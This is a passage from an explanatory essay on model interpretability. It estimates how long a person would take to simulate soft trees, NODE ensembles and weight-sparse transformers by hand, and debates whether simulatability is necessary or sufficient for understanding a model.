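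For ten features with one cut point each, combining the shares one feature at a time takes 2,044 multiplications. Weighting a single value per leaf takes another 1,024. At ten seconds per multiplication, the work takes eight and a half hours.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the design doesn't scale to many features. For datasets with more than 12, they trained ten trees on ten random features each and combined their votes, which makes the model less interpretable and the calculation ten times as long. An ordinary decision tree was more accurate than this ensemble on three of the four datasets that needed it, including one where the tree scored 93.9% and the ensemble scored 49.0%.

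Hardening the model may change its output, but a person then only has to compare each feature with its cut point and look up the leaf, which takes ten comparisons for ten features. Training may also move a cut point outside the range of the data, so the feature no longer matters. On a dataset about survival after surgery, the model used only one of the three features in all ten training runs.

### NODE: layers of soft trees

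Neural oblivious decision ensembles, or NODE, combine more of these difficulties. An oblivious tree applies the same test at every node of a level, so a tree of depth *d* has only *d* different tests but 2^*d* leaves. NODE makes a prediction as follows:

1. For each test, a tree calculates a weighted sum of the features, with learned weights that add up to 1. Training can concentrate the weight on one feature.
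2. A gate compares the sum with a threshold and produces two fractions, *c* and 1 − *c*.
3. The tree multiplies the fractions from its *d* tests in every combination, an operation called an outer product. If three gates give 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the path probabilities of the eight leaves range from 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.432 down to 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.008.
4. The tree uses the path probabilities to average its leaf values, as other soft trees do.
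5. The trees in the next layer receive the original features together with the outputs of the earlier trees.

Suppose a model has ten features and two layers of 100 trees each, every tree has a depth of 6 and one output, and none of the weights are zero. A tree in the first layer takes 60 multiplications for its weighted sums, 124 for the path probabilities and 64 for the leaf values. In the second layer, each test can use the ten features and the 100 first-layer outputs, so the weighted sums take 660 multiplications per tree. Both layers together take 109,600 multiplications, or almost 13 days without a break at about ten seconds each.

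The second layer is also harder to read. A reader can understand a test on debt immediately, but has to work out what tree 37 does before understanding a test on its output.

| Model | All leaves or units can contribute | Tests or units use many features | Many trees | Later parts use earlier outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tree with oblique splits | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Random forest | No | No | Yes | No |
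| Fully connected network | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deep neural decision tree, up to 12 features | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deep neural decision trees, more than 12 features | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| NODE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Simulating a substitute

If a network is too large to work through by hand, a person could instead use a small decision tree that imitates it. Tree regularisation, which Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Beyond Sparsity*, trains the network so that such a tree exists. During training, a standard algorithm fits a tree to the network's predictions. Training penalises the network for the average number of tests a case needs in this tree, as well as for its errors.

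Gradient descent can't use the penalty directly, because the tree doesn't change smoothly with the network's weights. A second network therefore learns to estimate the penalty from the first network's parameters. This nearly doubles the training time.

Wu and colleagues report that their method produces models that are easier for people to simulate than models trained with two standard penalties on the size of the weights. But only the tree becomes easier to simulate, because the network keeps its weights and its predictions take as much arithmetic as before. The standard penalty used in lasso regression could reduce the multiplications a person must do in the network itself more than their method does, by removing weights.

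How well the tree stands in for the network depends on its fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{cases where the substitute and the original give the same output}}{\text{all cases tested}}$$

Fidelity measures how often the tree agrees with the network, not how accurately either predicts the true outcomes. Across Wu and colleagues' datasets, the two agreed on about 85% to 90% of test cases. A tree with that fidelity would disagree with the network on 100 to 150 of every 1,000 loan applicants. As with people's guesses, high fidelity means little if the network nearly always gives the same output.

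A refused borrower who follows the tree to "refuse" has not checked the network's calculation, because the network may have refused for other reasons. If the tree and the network disagree, the tree does not help explain the network's decision.

One small tree may poorly imitate a network that treats different groups of cases differently. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) therefore allows a separate tree for each of several regions that people define in advance. A person first finds the region a case belongs to and then follows its tree. Each path can stay short, but there is more to read in total, and the person still works out the tree's prediction rather than the network's.

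### Networks with very few non-zero weights

Setting weights to zero shortens the network's actual calculation, since a person can skip every multiplication by zero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code this way in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, down to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

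At that rate, a model with a billion parameters has a million non-zero weights. Computing one token takes about two million operations, which would take a person 23 days at one operation per second, compared with 63 years if all the weights were non-zero. The model still isn't simulatable, but a person can follow parts of it.

Gao and colleagues traced three such parts, called circuits, by hand, spending roughly a day on each. They chose tasks that looked simple. In one, the model has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine edges. A node is a place where the network reads, computes or writes a number, and an edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes.

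In the model's first layer, one unit is positive for any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Attention in a later layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text. The model then predicts a double mark if that value is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

The second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text and outputs two if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average, and the full model did wrongly close long nested lists with a single bracket. Their account of the third task, tracking whether a variable holds a set or a string, is less complete.

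These circuits cover very little of the models. The quotation circuit uses only nine of the 41 edges that connect its four main components to the rest of the network. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary of the same work, says that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted. No one appears to have worked through a whole model of this kind by hand.

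A circuit can also be a substitute for the model it comes from. Gao and colleagues isolate a circuit by finding the smallest set of nodes that still does the task well when every other node is fixed at its average value. Someone who calculates the circuit's output therefore simulates this reduced model, and the full model may work differently.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found circuits that behave differently from the full model. In one task, a sentence mentions two people and the model must choose "him" or "her" to match the first. Drori extracted circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. On sentences with two people of the same gender, the full model gave the right word an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits gave it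 almost none. Drori set the removed nodes to zero instead of their averages, which made the circuits smaller and perhaps less faithful. The result is a criticism of how researchers extract circuits and leaves open whether sparse training is useful.

Another approach examines single weights in the full model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. They had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*", then tested the rule on new text. They found reliable rules for 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights they sampled in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones.

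Such a rule identifies which inputs a weight matters for, but not what the weight contributes to the calculation. Sparsity also makes the calculation easier. One unit that responds to numbers in the text has nine non-zero input weights, so a person can work out its total with nine multiplications. A comparable unit in an ordinary network of the width that Gao and colleagues mostly use would need 2,048 multiplications.

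Gao and colleagues estimate, however, that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, because modern chips are built for dense blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, reports that it is still difficult to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters. With ten million such parameters, a person doing one operation per second would need about 230 days to work through a single token.

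## Whether being able to simulate a model amounts to understanding it

Soft trees, ensembles with leaf weights and neural networks can take a person hours or years to work through. This suggests a short argument against them:

1. A model is interpretable only if a person can carry out its prediction in reasonable time.
2. These models need more steps than a person can manage.
3. Therefore, they are not interpretable.

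The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The first premise makes simulation necessary for interpretability, so a model that people can't simulate isn't interpretable. It leaves open whether people understand every model they can work through. Anyone who recommends a small tree only because people can follow it also assumes that being able to work through a model is enough to understand it.

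### Following the steps without understanding the model

People can complete a calculation correctly and learn little from it. In Slack and colleagues' experiment, participants beat chance when they worked through a small network, but not when one input changed and they had to give the new answer. They spent much less time on the changed input with every type of model, which suggests that they tried to reason from their first answer instead of repeating the calculation.

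A person can fill in every blank on the worksheet described earlier without noticing why the answer is "No". The first input changed from −85 to −89 and the second stayed at −17. Someone who understood the network could have answered without multiplying anything. The output can rise above its bias only if a unit in the second hidden layer is positive. One of those units has weights of zero and a negative bias, so it is always at 0. The other two had totals of −221.19 and −85.06, mainly because the first hidden unit is large and has negative weights into both. Lowering the first input makes that hidden unit even larger, so both totals fall further and the answer doesn't change.

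Trees can mislead people too. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, cite a study in which people looked at a drawing of a decision tree and named its most important feature. They tended to choose the feature at the root, which isn't always the most important. The loan tree, for example, tests income at the root, but for an applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 25, crossing the income threshold changes the predicted probability by 0.20, while crossing the debt threshold changes it by 0.40.

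John Searle, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, denies that a person could come to understand Chinese just by going through the steps of a program that simulates a Chinese speaker. Searle was writing about whether computers have minds, so his argument applies to predictive models only by analogy.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) write in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that they knew nobody who felt they grasped how a trained network tells a cat from a dog, even though researchers have every weight and operation of such a network. They think understanding requires a compact description. Three rules are enough to never lose at noughts and crosses, which has 255,168 possible games, but nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go.

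Their networks are far too large to work through by hand, so this example shows only that access to a model's parameters isn't enough to understand it. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) makes the same point about training, which remains hard to understand even with full access to the learning mechanism. Slack and colleagues' worksheet is better evidence that simulating a model isn't enough to understand it, because some people did complete the calculation.

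Slack and colleagues anticipated this objection. They present their tasks as a lower bound, so a model isn't interpretable if people can't do them, and may not be even if they can. They also call a model locally interpretable only if people can work out its prediction for both the original and the changed input, a standard the small network fails.

The reply defends the first premise, which claims only that simulation is necessary. It doesn't help someone who recommends a small tree just because people can follow it. They need a more demanding test. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) describes one by Muggleton and colleagues, in which people study a program briefly, hand it back and then use what they remember to classify new cases. Their average accuracy measures how comprehensible the program is. The test builds on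 an older criterion by Donald Michie, which requires people to perform better after a machine teaches them its rule than after they study the training data alone. Someone who mechanically fills in a worksheet would probably fail both tests.

### Understanding a model without calculating its output

People can also understand something important about a model without calculating any of its predictions. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. These patients had died less often because they received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would lose the treatment that had protected them. A doctor can spot this danger just from knowing that asthma lowers the predicted risk, but a clerk may miss it even after calculating a patient's risk correctly.

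Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, describes this kind of understanding using two ideas from the philosophy of science. People grasp a model to the extent that they can anticipate its general behaviour without calculating, or, on the second idea, to the extent that they can reason about it, manipulate it, or infer what would happen if something were different.

Linear models do well on both counts because a feature has the same effect everywhere. If one more unit of debt adds 0.10 to one applicant's score, it adds 0.10 to everyone's. A person can know this about a model with 1,000 features without adding up the 1,000 products. With a tree, a person can't infer the model's behaviour for one group of applicants from its behaviour for another, so Räz counts only small trees as interpretable. Räz accepts that linear models become harder to grasp as they gain features, and treats interpretability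 as a matter of degree.

The soft loan tree gives a similar result. Raising an applicant's debt always raises the predicted probability of default, because both debt gates then send more weight to the leaf with the higher value. A person can also prove that the lender, who refuses anyone above 0.25, will refuse every applicant with an income below 40 and a debt above 20:

- Both debt gates are above one half for these applicants. The low-income branch therefore gives a value above 0.50, which is halfway between its two leaves, and the high-income branch gives a value above 0.30.
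- The income gate sends more than half of the weight to the low-income branch, which has the higher value. The prediction is therefore above 0.40.

This proof involves no exponentials and holds at any temperature. Finding such a guarantee would be much harder in a tree with 255 gates that each use ten features, though a computer could help. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) defines intelligibility by which questions of this kind a computer can answer efficiently.

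Some authors reject the first premise. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) calls models "fathomable" if they meet Lipton's test and "intelligible" if a person can inspect them but not take them in all at once. Random forests and boosted trees are intelligible but not fathomable. Zerilli thinks they are obscure only because human memory and attention are limited. Deep networks are neither, because nobody can in practice separate the effects of so many interacting inputs.

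Zerilli doesn't discuss soft trees. A soft tree that uses one feature per gate is probably closer to the forests, since a person can read each gate separately, while one with oblique splits is closer to a network.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* is also less strict than the first premise. It requires a transparent model to meet only one of Lipton's three conditions, so a decomposable model could qualify without being simulatable.

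But people who haven't done the calculation can easily overestimate what they have understood. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people accurate explanations of decision trees and logistic regressions. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it supported and one that it gave no information about. They understood lists of important features and plots of the model's decisions best, but these also led them to the most unsupported conclusions. The model's structure was harder to understand but less misleading. People who drew unsupported conclusions also tended to be overconfident.

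### When someone needs the exact output

The usual defence of the first premise is that some purposes require the exact output. A defence attorney may know that a model gives younger clients higher risk scores, but still has to redo the calculation with the correct details to determine whether a client's score of 7 should have been a 5. Slack and colleagues add that the attorney may want to argue about how much a small change in those details would alter the score, which requires the kind of understanding that their second task measures.

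If the model's parameters are public, an independent expert can enter them into a separate program and check the score in seconds, with less risk of error than if the attorney did the arithmetic by hand. Hand simulation is most useful when the client can't afford an expert or the court doesn't trust the available software. A short calculation also lets the attorney go through each step in front of a judge.

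Other people affected by a decision may not need to check the calculation. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, argue that the right to an explanation is mainly a right to know the reasons that justify a decision. Explaining those reasons requires some understanding of the model, but not a full account of how it works. A borrower may accept that the lender calculated a score correctly and still object to the model's use of their postcode.

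The first premise is therefore too broad. Simulation is necessary for someone who has to confirm an exact output without a computer, but not for a doctor looking for a dangerous trend or a lender who wants a guarantee about a group of applicants.

### How many steps are too many

The second premise resembles an older idea from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who called computer simulations "epistemically opaque" when they involve too many relevant steps for a person to follow in reasonable time. Beisbart and Räz apply this idea to deep neural networks, both in training and in prediction. They add that people can understand how small decision trees make predictions.

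For Humphreys, opacity depends on the person as well as the model. According to *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), what is possible for someone in his sense depends on their time, money and computing power. So the same soft tree could be opaque to a borrower with a pencil and clear to a bank with a team of analysts.

The time a person needs to work through a soft tree by hand depends heavily on the available aids. With a printed table of the logistic function, they can look up the result at each gate instead of calculating an exponential. If this cuts the time per node from 30 seconds to 15, a soft tree of depth 5 takes about eight minutes instead of 15.

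But each new aid does part of the calculation for the person. A calculator could have a key for the logistic function, or one that evaluates a whole gate. A spreadsheet could evaluate all the gates, and the person would then be running the model rather than simulating it. The second premise is too vague to test without specifying which aids are allowed.

Layout matters too, as with the worksheets for small networks. Sokol and Vogt point out that a person studying one group of cases can ignore most of a large decision tree. That works for a soft tree only if the ignored branches have little weight.

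### An approximate answer with a stated error

A person can sometimes get a useful answer from a soft tree by evaluating only one path. Suppose the leaf at the end of the path has value *v* and path probability *P*, and the lowest and highest leaf values in the tree are *m* and *M*. The other leaves share the remaining weight, 1 − *P*, so the prediction must satisfy

$$Pv + (1-P)\,m \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; Pv + (1-P)\,M$$

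For an applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 2, leaf C of the soft loan tree has a path probability of 0.982 and a value of 0.10. The leaf values range from 0.10 to 0.70, so the prediction must be between 0.100 and 0.111. The exact prediction is 0.107.

Better labelling can narrow the range without any more gates. If the drawing of the tree lists the lowest and highest leaf values below each node, the person knows that the low-income branch lies between 0.30 and 0.70 and that leaf D is exactly 0.50. The range then shrinks to between 0.106 and 0.108.

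In a deeper tree, following one path saves much more work, but the range may be too wide to be useful. The table shows the range's width when leaf values run from 0 to 1 and every gate sends the same fraction of its input along the path.

| Fraction sent along the path | Range at depth 4 (4 of 15 gates evaluated) | Range at depth 10 (10 of 1,023 gates evaluated) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
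| 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.65 |

A strict reading of Lipton's definition excludes approximations. But if the whole range lies below the lender's cut-off of 0.25, the skipped gates can't change the decision, and the person can reproduce it without them. Such an approximation should therefore count as a simulation of the decision. It also lets the person partly check the probability. If the lender's computer had reported 0.18 for the applicant above, the person would know that something was wrong, because 0.18 is outside the range.

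This differs from working through a small tree that imitates a network. *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, a forum post on Lipton's definition, notes that a person who has only the substitute tree must infer approximately what the network does. A soft tree's range is correct for every applicant because it comes from the tree's own gates and leaves.

The method works worst for borderline cases. For the applicant with an income of 42 and a debt of 18, leaf C has a path probability of only 0.387, so the prediction could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.47. This range includes the cut-off, so the person has to evaluate the remaining gate.

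### What counts as a reasonable time

Critics can object that a "reasonable" time is too vague for a test. Lipton replies that people can disagree about it only within a few orders of magnitude. That is enough to rule out a language model that would take a person 63 years per token to simulate by hand, but it is harder to tell whether soft trees pass.

At 30 seconds per node, a soft tree with one feature per gate takes seven and a half minutes at depth 4 and eight and a half hours at depth 10, which is 68 times as long. Suppose the strictest critic allows five minutes and the most generous allows 100 times as much, or 500 minutes. The tree of depth 4 then falls between these limits, and the tree of depth 10 exceeds the higher one by about 12 minutes. If the higher limit were 1,000 times the lower, both trees would fall between them.

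Lipton's reply is more informative about soft trees than about hard ones. Each extra level roughly doubles the work in a soft tree, so two people whose time limits differ by a factor of 100 would differ by only about seven levels on the depth they allow. In a hard tree, their limits could be 8 and 800 levels.

Errors are a better reason to exclude the tree of depth 10. It takes about 8,200 operations, so a person who gets 99% of them right makes around 80 mistakes. Most would hardly affect the prediction, but if the person's result differed from the computer's, they couldn't tell which result was wrong. With the tree of depth 4, they would make about one mistake on average and could find it by repeating the calculation. A careful attorney could use the smaller tree to check a score, but working through the larger one by hand is too unreliable.

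### Features without a meaning

A person can do a short, accurate calculation and still learn nothing useful from it. Sokol and Vogt give the example of a linear model that has few weights but takes embeddings as inputs, which are lists of numbers that another model calculated from the original data. They argue that such a model is no longer interpretable and that reasoning about it helps little. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) raises a similar concern about science, where embeddings may represent quantities that mean nothing to researchers in the field.

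Meaningless features make a decision harder to check, and checking decisions is the best reason to simulate a model. A borrower can see from their own records that a debt of 28 should have been 18, but they can't check an embedding value of 0.37 this way. Meaningless features therefore weaken the case for simulating a model, even though a defender of simulatability could answer that they are a failure of decomposability, which is a separate condition.

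To check a feature's value, a person would have to recalculate it from the original data, which could mean working through a large neural network. If the test for simulatability counted steps from the original data, developers could not make a model look simulatable by moving most of the calculation into its features. A small tree that uses embeddings would then usually fail.

The rule would also affect models that many people consider simple. Lipton notes that linear models often need heavily engineered features to perform as well as deep networks, which tend to use raw or lightly processed data. An engineered feature such as the ratio of debt to income adds only one division, but others may take pages of work by hand.

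### Standards that depend on the domain

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is a prominent advocate of interpretable models, but she doesn't require that people can work through all of them by hand. Sokol and Vogt cite her for the view that interpretability depends on the domain and that no single definition can cover it. On this view, a model is interpretable if its form follows constraints that suit the problem. Sokol and Vogt point out that this fits Lipton's decomposability and algorithmic transparency but doesn't require simulatability.

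*Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* by Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) includes small decision trees and scoring systems in its list of challenges, and people can often work through these by hand. The list also includes neural networks that reason from similar past cases, and networks whose internal parts researchers try to separate so that each has a distinct role. Nobody could work through an image-recognition network by hand, so requiring simulation for understanding would exclude such networks however clear their parts became.

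A standard that varies by domain could let developers choose whichever version their model meets. Sokol and Vogt worry that such a standard often assumes an audience with technical and specialist knowledge. A model may be clear to the engineers who built it and to a hospital's doctors, but not to the patient. They therefore want designers to ask who needs to understand a model, and in what situation, before choosing how to explain it.

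Grote takes a similar approach to medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity*, treating opacity as a problem only to the extent that it may prevent a model from working well in new settings or doctors from making good decisions with it. Neither purpose obviously requires anyone to redo the model's arithmetic. A hospital could test a soft tree on patients from other regions and show doctors which gates most influenced a prediction. But if a patient disputed their risk score in court, their lawyer might still need a calculation short enough to do by hand.
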